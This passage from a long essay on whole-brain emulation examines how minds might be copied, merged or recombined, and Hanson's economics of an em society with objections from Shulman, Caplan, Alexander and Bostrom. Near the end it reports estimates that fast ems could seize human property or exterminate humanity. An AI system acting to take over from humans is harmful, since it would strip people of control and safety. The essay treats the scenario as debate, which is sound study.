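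BT also had about six years to adapt between his operation and the tests. Some earlier patients with similar remnants, tested within months of surgery, did have trouble sharing certain kinds of information. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suspects that the brain reroutes its signals during the first year (Fernandez 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Nobody tested BT soon after surgery, so he may never have had the problem. He is also only one patient, and some of the tests had very few trials.

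Most importantly, BT's two hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation, so each had already learned the other's codes. His case shows that a few tens of millions of fibres can carry what two such hemispheres need to exchange, but hemispheres from different people would have to learn each other's codes from scratch.

Researchers also disagree about what the corpus callosum does for consciousness. The classical view is that cutting it leaves two conscious minds in one head. *An information integration theory of consciousness* takes this view, and in its simplified model, one integrated system becomes two when the links are cut. Sotala and Valpola's proposal to join two minds would reverse this process. But *Visual integration across fixation* describes a split-brain patient who could combine information from the two sides of his vision deliberately, though not automatically,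 and concludes that the conscious mind stays whole. Bekir and colleagues think that in such patients, one hemisphere may be picking up cues from what the other makes the body do. If the mind does stay whole without the corpus callosum, a similar connection between two people might let them share information without making them one person.

### Twins with a connected brain

A few people have grown up with a physical connection between their brains. According to *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies*, one review of twins joined at the head found fused brain tissue in about 30% of pairs. The best-known pair are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, who have a bridge of tissue between their thalami. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that passes most sensory signals to the cortex.

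Their family says each girl can sense some of what the other sees, tastes and feels. When they were toddlers, doctors covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light at the other, and recorded a response from the first twin's brain. Researchers have published very few controlled tests, so most other evidence comes from relatives, doctors and journalists. By all accounts the twins are two people with their own tastes and tempers, and they sometimes argue.

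*When Two Become One* defines a mind merger as distinct minds combining into a unified one. The Hogans don't seem to meet that definition, though they may share more than any other two people. Their case shows that a link between brains can carry sensations without turning two people into one, at least when the link runs through the thalamus rather than from cortex to cortex. It is much weaker evidence about joining adults, because the Hogans' brains developed with the bridge already in place, and each learned its code while receiving signals from the other.

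### Sending a message from brain to brain

Experimenters have connected adults' brains too, though the link carried only yes-or-no answers. Fortune (2015) describes a guessing game in which University of Washington researchers linked pairs of people nearly a mile apart. One player thought of an object and the other asked questions about it. To answer, the first player looked at one of two flickering lights, and a cap of electrodes detected which. If the answer was yes, a magnetic coil stimulated the second player's visual cortex strongly enough to make them see a flash. Players identified the object in 72% of the real games, against 18% of control games in which the coil had no effect.

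Each answer carried a single bit of information, and the experiment avoided the private-code problem altogether. The second player saw a flash rather than receiving the first player's thought of "yes". She knew that a flash meant yes because somebody had told her beforehand, so the players could have used a torch instead.

The rat hippocampus experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to showing a shared code, since patterns derived from some rats' activity improved other rats' memory. But in a simple task, a pattern could help by putting the hippocampus into a state that is generally good for storing memories, without carrying any particular memory.

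### Transplants between animals

Biologists have transplanted living brain tissue between animals for decades, and some of these transplants work well. In 1990, Martin Ralph and colleagues destroyed the part of hamsters' brains that acts as a daily clock and replaced it with tissue from hamster fetuses. Some of the donors carried a mutation that shortens the day to about 20 hours. The recipients became active on a regular schedule again, and their daily cycle now matched the donor's in length.

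Someone selling modules from emulations would hope for this result, a part that works in a new brain and keeps its own character. But a clock has about the simplest output possible. It only has to signal the time to the rest of the brain, and every hamster's brain responds to the same signal.

Cortex is a harder case. In 2016, Falkner and colleagues put neurons from mouse embryos into the damaged visual cortex of adult mice. Over the following weeks, the new cells received connections from the usual regions and began responding to particular visual patterns, much as the lost cells would have. In 2022, Revah and colleagues grew clumps of human cortical tissue from stem cells and implanted them in newborn rats. The human neurons responded when something moved the rats' whiskers, and the rats learned to lick for water when the experimenters activated the human cells with light.

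So even an adult brain can accept new cortex, and a young rat can use cells from another species. But the new tissue in each of these cortical transplants was immature, with no code of its own, and it adapted to the host's. Nobody has shown that cortex transplanted from a trained adult carries its training into another animal. If an engineer gave the accountant a musician's auditory cortex instead of immature tissue, learning to hear through it might require overwriting the musician's skill.

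### Translating one brain's code into another's

Private codes would matter less if somebody could translate between them. In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues showed that this is partly possible. They scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and looked at a region at the base of the temporal lobe that helps to recognise objects. The method, called hyperalignment, works like this:

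1. At each moment of the film, the scanner gives a list of activity levels for one person's region, and another list for everybody else's.
2. All the viewers are seeing the same thing at that moment, so their lists ought to stand for roughly the same content.
3. Software finds the rotation that brings one person's lists as close as possible to another's, over thousands of moments.
4. The researchers test the rotation on a part of the film that the software did not use to find it.

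With these translations, the team could compare one person's brain activity with other people's to identify which 18-second stretch of the film that person was watching. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when they matched the brains by anatomy alone and less than 1% by guessing. Translations based on the film also worked for still pictures of faces and objects.

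In the toy memory, a translation like this solves the problem completely. Suppose Bob's cues are always *R* times Alice's and his outputs are always *S* times hers, where *R* and *S* are rotations. Bob stores an association as *S y xᵀ Rᵀ*. If an engineer multiplies this by *Sᵀ* on the left and *R* on the right, the rotations cancel and leave *y xᵀ*, which is the change Alice would have made if she had learned the same association. Adding that change to Alice's memory would give her Bob's memory of the client's name.

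Translating between real brains will be harder. Each point in Haxby's scans averaged the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and memories presumably depend on finer patterns. Better recordings give some reason for hope. In 2023, Safaie and colleagues aligned electrode recordings from different monkeys making the same movements, and a decoder trained on one monkey's recordings then worked on another's. The shared core in Wang and colleagues' model of mouse vision also relies on something common to all the mice. But these are codes for seeing and moving, which different animals have to use in similar ways, and nobody has translated the memory of a particular event from one brain to another.

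A rotation also works only if both people have the same set of ideas, arranged in the same way. If Bob is a chemist and Alice is not, his memory of an experiment will involve concepts that have no counterpart in her brain. Translation cannot supply them, so the engineer would first have to give her those concepts and any others they depend on, which would mean moving a large part of Bob's education.

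Emulation would at least make the translations much easier to find. Haxby's volunteers watched one film in a noisy scanner, whereas an engineer could show two ems any number of films and record every neuron in both. Restoring the ems from saved copies afterwards would prevent boredom. If translation between human memories is possible at all, it would probably happen first in ems.

### Reading an em's surface thoughts

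Although Hanson doubts that specialised copies could easily merge, he expects that ems could read one another's minds to some extent. In his book, he suggests they could do this by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. For example, if one em's visual cortex took on the pattern that another's had a moment before, the first em would see roughly what the second had been seeing or imagining.

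Emulations might be able to read each other's surface thoughts even if their memories can't be merged. Reading a surface thought requires only a brief match in one area of the brain, while merging memories requires combining two lifetimes of synaptic changes. A failed reading would confuse the reader, but the operators could restore her, whereas a bad merge could damage everything she knows.

Experiments on mice suggest that imposing a pattern of neural activity can produce an experience. The Sociable reports that at a conference in February 2026, the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli described writing designed patterns into a mouse's brain and making it "hallucinate a particular percept". However, the experimenters had first recorded how that mouse's neurons responded to real images, and they based the patterns on those recordings.

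Two recent copies of the accountant would be in almost the same position as that mouse. Each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, so the software would only need to copy the activity across. But the activity would mean slightly less to the receiving copy with each week the two had spent apart. A thought about a new client might not mean much to a copy who had never met him, because the copied activity would not call up the memories behind the thought.

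An em who wanted to read a stranger's thoughts would also need a translation. Haxby's results suggest that she could get one for what the stranger was seeing, and probably for common objects and actions. She would have far more trouble translating his private associations, such as the one between the smell of floor polish and his grandmother.

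## What would a society of minds copied whole look like?

Copying an emulation should be as easy as copying any other software, but joining two may never work well. Robin Hanson's account of a society of emulations depends on this difference. He set out the main ideas in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed them in *The Age of Em* (2016).

In Hanson's model, engineers can copy a mind cheaply and run it faster or slower than a human brain, but apart from a limited set of tweaks they can't redesign it. (He also assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.)

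He needs to assume only cheap copying to conclude that wages will fall, training will cost almost nothing per worker, short-lived copies will do most of the work, and the workforce will grow as fast as factories can build computers. For other conclusions, he must also assume that nobody can redesign the minds. These include his claims that nearly all workers will be copies of a fairly small number of real people, that they will grow old and retire, and that they will still want friends and lovers. In 1994 he wrote that the era of uploads would end once people could merge copies or split off "partials" of minds, and that it was hard to project beyond that point.

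### Why wages fall

Hanson's original example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, who would start life without the original's savings, spouse or job. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, the copy can instead borrow the price of her hardware and repay it from her earnings.

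Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 human lawyers each earn $100 an hour and that running an em costs $5 an hour. Clients fill their most valuable needs first, so each extra hour of legal work is worth less as lawyers multiply. Say it loses half its value whenever their number quadruples. With *n* lawyers, an extra hour is then worth

*v*(*n*) = $100 × √(1,000 / *n*)

Copying continues as long as *v* exceeds the cost of running another worker:

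| Lawyers at work | Value of an extra hour | Gain per hour from one more copy | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $95 | $100,000 |
| 4,000 | $50 | $45 | $200,000 |
| 25,000 | $20 | $15 | $500,000 |
| 400,000 | $5 | $0 | $2 million |

Each lawyer earns 95% less, but lawyers as a group earn 20 times more. Their total earnings would fall if the value of extra legal work dropped fast enough. Hanson expects total wages to make up a larger share of world income.

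Copying stops sooner if nobody suitable will work for so little. If the lawyer refuses to make copies who would earn less than $20, the number settles at 25,000. But if somebody then scans an equally good lawyer who will work for $5, her copies can take over the whole trade. Such a rival is more likely when more people have been scanned. According to Hanson, if about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities, or between $5 and $20 in this example. Pairing each person with each tweak already gives a million possible workers, so employers should find several good candidates for most jobs.

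Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller version of the rule, which in symbols is

*w* = *h* + *T* / (*nH*) + *m*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *h* is the hourly cost of hardware, and *T* is the cost of training an em for the job. The *n* copies share that training cost over the *H* hours each works. The last term, *m*, is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

The formula doesn't include talent. A brilliant lawyer costs no more to copy than a mediocre one, so most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear. According to a passage from the book on Econlib, employers who now hire few lawyers and many janitors because lawyers cost more would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

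Shulman points out that if hardware is scarce at first, copies will bid against each other for it, so its price will rise while wages fall. Governments could try to stop wages from falling by limiting copying, but Hanson thinks this would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. The process won't begin until hardware is cheap, because nobody would copy a contract lawyer at the $20,000 to $80,000 an hour mentioned earlier.

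### Train once, copy many times

Suppose training a lawyer costs $500,000. A human who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years spreads this over 80,000 hours, or $6.25 an hour. An em employer could put 100 copies through different kinds of training for $50 million and keep only the best. If 400,000 copies of that one each work 2,000 hours, the training costs about six cents an hour.

Hanson concludes that employers will want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary little. Employers lose one training course if a trainee fails, but they can fill an entire profession with copies of a brilliant one. He also expects most working ems to be near the age when people do their job best, which he puts at 50 or more subjective years, because employers can keep copying an em from that point in her career. Children will be rare, and many adults will remember the same childhood.

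### Copies that last an hour

An em who works 12 hours of every 24 needs hardware for all 24. Her employer can avoid most of the cost of her off hours by copying her when she is rested and ending the copy when it finishes its task. Hanson calls such copies spurs. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three and will do most em work, often in tasks that take about a subjective hour. He bases the hour on fatigue research, which finds that mental performance drops by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest.

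Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes an em surgeon who sleeps well once. Her employer saves her in that state, starts a copy in the morning, deletes it when it tires, and starts another for the next operation, so no copy ever needs to sleep. In another example, an em takes a holiday every day and makes a thousand copies each morning. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holidays and is willing to work hard for one day.

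An em can also use spurs to convince another em without revealing what she knows. Copies of both meet inside a sealed simulation, where her copy explains everything and the other copy decides whether it is convinced. Only a yes or no leaves the simulation, and then both copies end.

Many people would refuse to live like this, but Hanson's argument requires only a few who would accept it, because they are the ones who will be copied. Spurs forget what they learn on the job, so work that depends on knowing a client still needs a longer-lived em.

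### Clans

All the copies of one scanned human make up a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Members will trust one another more than family members or identical twins do now, and the clan will borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages on their behalf. Lenders could discourage deliberate default by refusing loans to everyone in the defaulter's clan.

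The best clan in a trade might earn slightly more than the bare minimum. In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson extrapolates from today's spread of wages and estimates that the world's best person at a task is just over 3% more productive than the second best. In a 70-hour work week, the best clan could therefore give each worker about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and still match its nearest rival.

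But the best clan's copies can compete with one another. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that any em facing deletion would accept a slightly lower wage than her copies, and that one defector, copied many times, would wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson replied that the clan pays for each member's training and marketing and takes a share of her wages. Her contract bars her from jobs that pay too little to cover that share, and he expects clans without such contracts to go bankrupt. This is a good reason to expect wages to cover training, but it doesn't show that the workers will get the 20 minutes. As another reader noted, whoever controls the clan can spend the surplus on something else.

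### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would favour groups far more unified than this. Members of a superorganism would let the group delete them whenever that served its aims, which would allow it to do several things that more self-interested ems would resist:

1. It could save an em at regular intervals, find the moment when she worked best, and use a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
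2. It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. The gains would accumulate.
3. It could test one saved em's loyalty exhaustively, then replace each of her copies before experience had time to change its values.

Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage is decisive. A lineage that produces 10% more per hour can pay up to 10% more for hardware than its rivals earn, so it can bid up the price until they can no longer afford to run.

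Some people may already have views that would let them accept deletion if their copies survived. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even an em who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another, since she cares about them all equally.

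War could favour superorganisms even more. Suppose one country can destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-interested people would be horrified, but a superorganism could rebuild its population from saved copies as soon as it had captured or built enough hardware. It might consider the loss no worse than its everyday deletions.

Shulman also describes how such groups could keep the peace. Rival superorganisms could set up joint inspection teams and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that no inspector could pass on military secrets. Enough such agreements could produce a single world authority. It might ban dangerous weapons and protect a democratic constitution, or it might be a permanent tyranny.

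### Contracts or shared values?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of these gains more cheaply. An em can agree, before it is copied, that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to keep running. Ems will need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a clan costs little extra.

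He also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. Shulman seems to picture a mind's values as a small file that every copy can carry unchanged, but values may be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned. Copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, which someone would have to detect and correct. Evolution has long been fitting people for loyal teams, and making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

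Hanson's third objection is that a superorganism would lose innovation if it kept restarting a single em, because what her copies learn may be hard to merge. One em who is best at the average task may also be much worse than a specialist at each particular task.

The objection about innovation is strong against a group with one template, but Shulman allows new copies to be saved after a period of learning. A superorganism could keep hundreds of specialist templates and test each for loyalty, although it would again have to check that their values still agree. The weakness of contracts is that somebody must enforce them, since a copy that agreed in the morning to end at five o'clock may feel differently at five. Few people would honour a contract that gave them a 90% chance of dying in a war.

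Hanson and Shulman disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Hanson's model relies on spurs who are content to end. He also accepts that copies of one highly trained em will find it easier to agree on values. He expects their groups to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but sees no reason for them to become as large as a civilisation.

### Why the workers would keep human motives

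If nobody can write new motives into a mind, employers can only choose among the motives people already have. Falling wages would therefore select among existing kinds of people. In the 1994 essay, the winners are capable people who value life even when it is hard, and investors speed up this selection by looking for them. *The Age of Em* describes typical ems as smart, conscientious workaholics who are more likely than people today to be married and religious, because research links these traits to productivity.

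Hanson wrote in 1994 that employers might go beyond selection by combining crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with the ability to repeat an experiment from the same starting point. He suspected that people vary enough to make this unnecessary. His two best-known critics doubt that the workers would stay as human as he expects.

### Caplan: employers would choose docile slaves

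The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most robot-like humans, whom he describes as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a later post, Caplan (2016) argues that most ems would be slaves. He expects that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Human owners would then decide, out of self-interest, whom to copy and under what conditions.

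Past slave owners often had to offer rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who punished everyone below the level of the best tenth would have to punish nine slaves in ten. An owner of copies could find out what they can do by running a few dozen under life-or-death incentives, then use threats of pain to hold all the others to that standard. Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable still, because nobody has to spend money frightening them. He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a wonderful outcome for humans.

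In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that the first ems will be well-paid volunteers from a world that forbids slavery. Scanning will destroy their brains, so they are unlikely to agree to it if they expect to wake up as slaves. Low wages also remove most of the profit from slavery. If a free em lawyer earns $5 an hour and her hardware costs $5 an hour, an owner who refused to pay her would still have to pay for the hardware, and so would gain almost nothing. Threats of pain also seem to work only for routine physical labour, and most em jobs will be complex.

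Caplan answers that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built a bomb quickly under the threat of death. This is only one case, and the scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. A reader, Peter McCluskey, raised a practical problem with Caplan's view. If ems run a thousand times faster than people, an owner who checks on them once a day will leave them alone for nearly three of their years at a time.

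Hanson also argues from history that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. Hansen (2016), a critic of Hanson, objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of his statements about slavery are wrong. The figure for the US South is too low, since enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860. Historical shares are a poor guide in any case because, as Hanson acknowledges, if slavery is legal and somebody enslaves one productive em, her copies could fill an entire industry.

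The two economists tried to measure how much of the book depends on docility. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages and concluded that the book was about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside a few quotations as misread or impossible to judge, and counted 12 disagreements out of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots and, for example, never disagree with one another. Without that belief, the book would be 31% wrong by Caplan's judgement.

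Hanson's main defence is that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He adds that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. But this evidence concerns people who largely chose their careers and had to compete for them. An em who receives a well-defined task every hour might need less ambition. So Caplan's prediction is more plausible for spurs doing standard tasks than for managers, inventors or anyone who has to find out what needs doing.

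### Alexander: a few tweaks would be enough

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's account of how ems would live, but argues that the tweaks Hanson allows would soon strip them of their humanity. Psychiatric drugs already change motivation without redesigning the brain, and a simulated drug could act on a single brain region without risking liver damage. Hanson writes that ems might suppress their own sexuality, and Alexander expects this to happen almost immediately.

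Two other tweaks worry him more. Employers could keep every worker on a perfected stimulant so that her mind never wandered from the task. They could also control the parts of her brain that produce reward, so that she wanted only to finish the job. He considers that worse than slavery. In the end, ems might be parts of an economy that grows without serving anyone's purposes.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human habits survived because they were useful. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and people who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He points out that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the kind of worker employers in an em economy would want to copy unchanged.

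This is a reasonable case against drugging a manager, but a much weaker one against drugging a spur who will exist for an hour and meet nobody. Alexander's criticism also points to a gap in the premise that minds can't be redesigned, since employers could find useful drugs by trial and error. Human motives would be most likely to survive in jobs where their value takes months to appear, provided employers ran their tests long enough to notice it.

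Even if Hanson is right about productivity, the result may not be good. He asks readers who dislike em society to consider the point of view of its residents, who he says will mostly be glad to exist. Alexander replies that selecting people who enjoy endless work would make almost any society look happy from the inside, and that people today are entitled to defend their own values.

### How fast, and at what risk to humans?

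Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, compared with about 15 years for the world economy now. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal model in which machines can first raise wages, by making human workers more productive, and later lower them, by replacing those workers. Once factories can produce workers as well as machines, growth depends mainly on how fast they can reproduce themselves. Machine shops today can make machines equal to their own mass in one to three months. Hanson also notes that farming and industry each brought an enormous jump in growth.

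Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning laws, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that earlier economies also faced obstacles and eventually overcame them. The factory figure is best read as an upper limit on speed, because an economy grows only as fast as its slowest essential input. Hanson gives no comparable estimate for mines, power lines or permits, and Caplan offers no calculation for his much lower limit. The arguments about wages, clans and spurs don't depend on the economy doubling every month.

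Faster minds could also make the era dangerous for humans, who would own much of the economy but do little of its work. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, they would have about a 40% chance of doing so that year. Hanson offers no guarantee against this, but he calls it a reasonable hope that ems will protect human property because their own retirement savings will depend on the same laws. After a public debate in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, and Hanson clarified that he had meant at most 30%. Caplan thinks the danger would be real if ems were like humans, but small if, as he expects, owners chose docile ones.

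### If the copies are not faithful

Hanson assumes that each em starts as a particular person and goes on learning as that person would. The first emulations might instead be generic, or drift because their update rules are slightly wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that generic emulations can learn a job and that drifting ones stay reliable for at least a day.

| Claim | Faithful copies | Generic copies | Copies that drift |
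|---|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Yes, once enough able people compete | Yes for jobs they can learn, unless one company owns the only good template | Yes for short jobs. Long ones cost more, because employers must keep replacing workers |
| Employers train one em and copy her many times | Yes | Yes, but the first training takes much longer because she starts without an expert's skills | Only if training finishes before the drift does serious harm |
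| Copies that last an hour do most of the work | Yes | Yes, after training | Even more so, since every restart removes the drift |
| A thousand clans of exceptional people earn most wages | Yes, if tweaks don't matter more than talent | No. Groups that share a template or a training history take their place | At first, but members who run for long become less alike and less able to trust each other |
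| Workers keep human motives | At first, though selection and tweaks may change them | Probably, but without anyone's personal loyalties or past | For a day or so. After that, nobody can be sure |
| Superorganisms outcompete other groups | Possible, though Hanson's objections apply | Possible, since copies of one template start with the same values | Only if they restart members often, which limits what each can learn |
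| The economy doubles every month | Only if factories, energy and materials all keep up | The same, after a slower start | Less likely, because long projects need workers who stay reliable |

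## What changes if minds can be taken apart and recombined?

Hanson's model applies to minds that stay whole. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a possible economy that trades in pieces of minds and might end up with no people in it.

### The outsourcing scenario

1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Neuroscience and AI improve gradually, until engineers can isolate a module from one uploaded mind, such as the part that handles language, and connect it to modules from others.
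3. The modules may need training before they can communicate.
4. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. If several standards survive, some modules may specialise in translating between them.
5. Uploads stop using their own abilities when they can rent better ones. They buy time on an arithmetic module to do their accounts and hire a language module to put their thoughts into words. Eventually they let an executive module read their goals and manage their lives.
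6. Uploads who still do all this for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so over time the others outcompete them.

Whole minds might run out of resources and become extinct, or they might survive in the same numbers but make up an ever smaller share of a growing population. Bostrom would call even the second outcome a disaster, because their competitors would take up space, sunlight and matter that the whole minds could have put to better use.

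Bostrom also gives the case against his scenario. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, before the three worked well together. Standards would then be almost useless, and the most efficient unit would be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that modules would need this tailoring. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which can't copy a module at will or exchange large amounts of data with someone else's cortex.

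The evidence from brains so far suggests that modules taken from different people, at least as adults, would not easily work together, because each brain learns its own code. A supplier might avoid the problem by training immature modules to a common standard, but couldn't simply extract a great mathematician's talent and sell it.

Bostrom returned to the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 18* summarises it, the book adds that minds become less distinct as individuals as they outsource more of their thinking. This could happen long before whole minds disappear. If a million lawyers rent the same language module, they will start to sound alike, even if each keeps her own memories and wishes.

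### How much misfit could recombination survive?

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose 1,000 people have copies available for work, and a job uses five abilities, each in its own module. Scores on each ability follow a bell curve, and a worker's value is the sum of her five scores, measured in standard deviations from the average.

An employer who has to hire whole people will choose the one with the highest total. If the five abilities are independent, the totals have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The best of 1,000 people is typically 3.24 standard deviations above average, so her total is about 2.24 × 3.24 = 7.2. An employer who can recombine minds will take the best module of each kind, for a total of 5 × 3.24 = 16.2. Recombination is better if poor fit between the modules lowers that total by less than 9.

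| Correlation between abilities | Best whole person | Best recombination | Margin | Margin for each pair of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so the first row is too favourable to recombination. The last column accounts for the ten pairs that five modules form, each of which may fit badly. With a correlation of 0.5, an average loss of 0.37 per pair cancels the whole advantage of recombination.

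Standards matter even more if engineers divide minds into smaller parts, because finer division makes recombination harder without a standard and easier with one. With 20 independent abilities instead of five, the margin grows to about 50, but the number of pairs grows to 190, so each pair can lose only 0.26. If each module only has to fit a common standard, there are 20 fits to get right, and each can lose 2.5, compared with 1.8 for five modules.

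Employers could also start by replacing a single module. If the abilities are independent, the best whole worker's weakest score will typically be about 0.3. Replacing that worker's weakest module with the best available one adds about 3, a third of the full gain, and leaves six of the ten original pairs of modules intact. Bostrom's scenario could therefore begin with employers renting one module, long before anyone could build a mind from the modules of five different people.

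### Why a mind might stay together

Bostrom refers readers who want to judge his scenario to the economics of firms, particularly the work of Ronald Coase. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asks why companies exist if markets coordinate production so well. Some industries managed with less organisation, such as the Lancashire cotton trade, where a weaver could rent power and a workroom and get looms and yarn on credit.

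Coase argues that firms exist because using a market has a cost. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract to follow instructions within certain limits, which replaces a long series of separate deals. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

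No transaction is needed for one brain region to use another's output. Suppose an accountant em's hardware costs $5 an hour, and the part of her that does arithmetic takes up 2% of it but is busy only 5% of the time. Keeping that part costs her 10 cents an hour, while renting the same hardware only when she needs it would cost half a cent an hour. She would save 9.5 cents an hour, minus the cost of finding a supplier, translating the signals and checking the results. If she needs arithmetic ten times an hour, renting saves money if each exchange costs less than about a cent. If she needs it a thousand times an hour, each exchange must cost less than about a hundredth of a cent.

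Coase's theory also suggests that attention and judgement would be among the last abilities people gave up. He expects firms to replace markets where a buyer cannot say in advance exactly what she will need. "Add up these numbers" is easy to put in a contract, but "notice anything odd about this client" is not. Bostrom's executive modules would therefore be difficult to sell.

But Coase's argument is about modules having one owner, and that owner could still get them from different people. An employer might buy five modules from five people and keep them together permanently rather than renting them. High market costs would be a reason to keep the bundle together, but only the problem of fit is a reason to take every module from the same person.

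### Parts that engineers can remove but not exchange

Deleting a part of a brain is easier than connecting a new one, so there may be a long period in which engineers can trim ems but not recombine them. Hanson has suggested that many jobs might need only 10% to 50% of the brain. If hardware costs fall in proportion, the lawyers in the earlier wage example would be affected like this:

| Share of the brain kept | Hourly cost and wage | Lawyers at work | Total pay per hour |
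|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 400,000 | $2 million |
| 50% | $2.50 | 1.6 million | $4 million |
| 10% | $0.50 | 40 million | $20 million |

The incentive to trim emulations would be strong. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an emulation that does the same work with 10% less processing could take over a whole industry, and that its developer could charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee.

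Hanson expects milder changes in *The Age of Em* than in his later post. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, because the brain's design is complex. They are more likely to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, including those that support social life and those shared with most other mammals.

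Trimming would leave much of Hanson's society in place. Each worker would still come from one person and belong to that person's clan, which could keep a complete copy in storage. But a trimmed worker would be less independent. If she lost the circuits she used to plan her own life, she would need an adviser and couldn't easily change jobs. She could get advice by talking, since language is a standard they already share. A mild form of Bostrom's outsourcing therefore doesn't require connecting modules from different brains.

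### Wages, clans and loyalty

If modules are exchangeable, competition will push the price of each one towards the cost of running it, as it does with the wages of whole ems. A thousand people with five exchangeable modules each give employers 10¹⁵ possible combinations, instead of the million possible workers in Hanson's model, although most combinations will fit together badly. Owners could charge more only if they controlled something scarce, such as a standard everyone has to use or a module clearly better than the next best. In 1994, Hanson suggested that families of copies might limit their own numbers to keep prices up, and the owner of an outstanding module could do the same. The income would go to the module's owner and might never reach the mind using it.

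A mind made from five people belongs to five clans or to none, which creates problems for lending and law. Hanson has suggested that the law could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, with insurance to cover the fines. But suppose each recombined mind has five modules, and each module runs in a million minds. If a recombined accountant steals from a client, a rule that punishes every mind sharing a module with her could apply to almost five million minds. Bostrom also warns that recombining modules may have unexpected effects, so a mind made from five modules with perfect records could still steal, and the owner of each module could blame the combination.

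This also gives employers a good reason not to try every combination. Hanson notes that large numbers of standardised workers have an advantage in building a reputation, and most of the 10¹⁵ combinations would have no track record. Employers would probably choose a few that had done well in long tests and copy those millions of times. Hanson already expects them to copy whole teams that work well together. Copies of a successful combination could borrow, insure and negotiate as a group, much as a clan does. Clans might therefore return in a new form, with members who share a design instead of an ancestor.

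The effect on loyalty depends on whether a mind's values sit mostly in one module. If they do, an employer could give every worker the same tested executive module and vary the rest to suit the job, which would answer Hanson's worry that specialised copies will come to want different things. But if values are mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, as Hanson suspects, every new part might bring some of its donor's fears and attachments, and a recombined workforce would be harder to trust than a clan.

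### Owning and counting people

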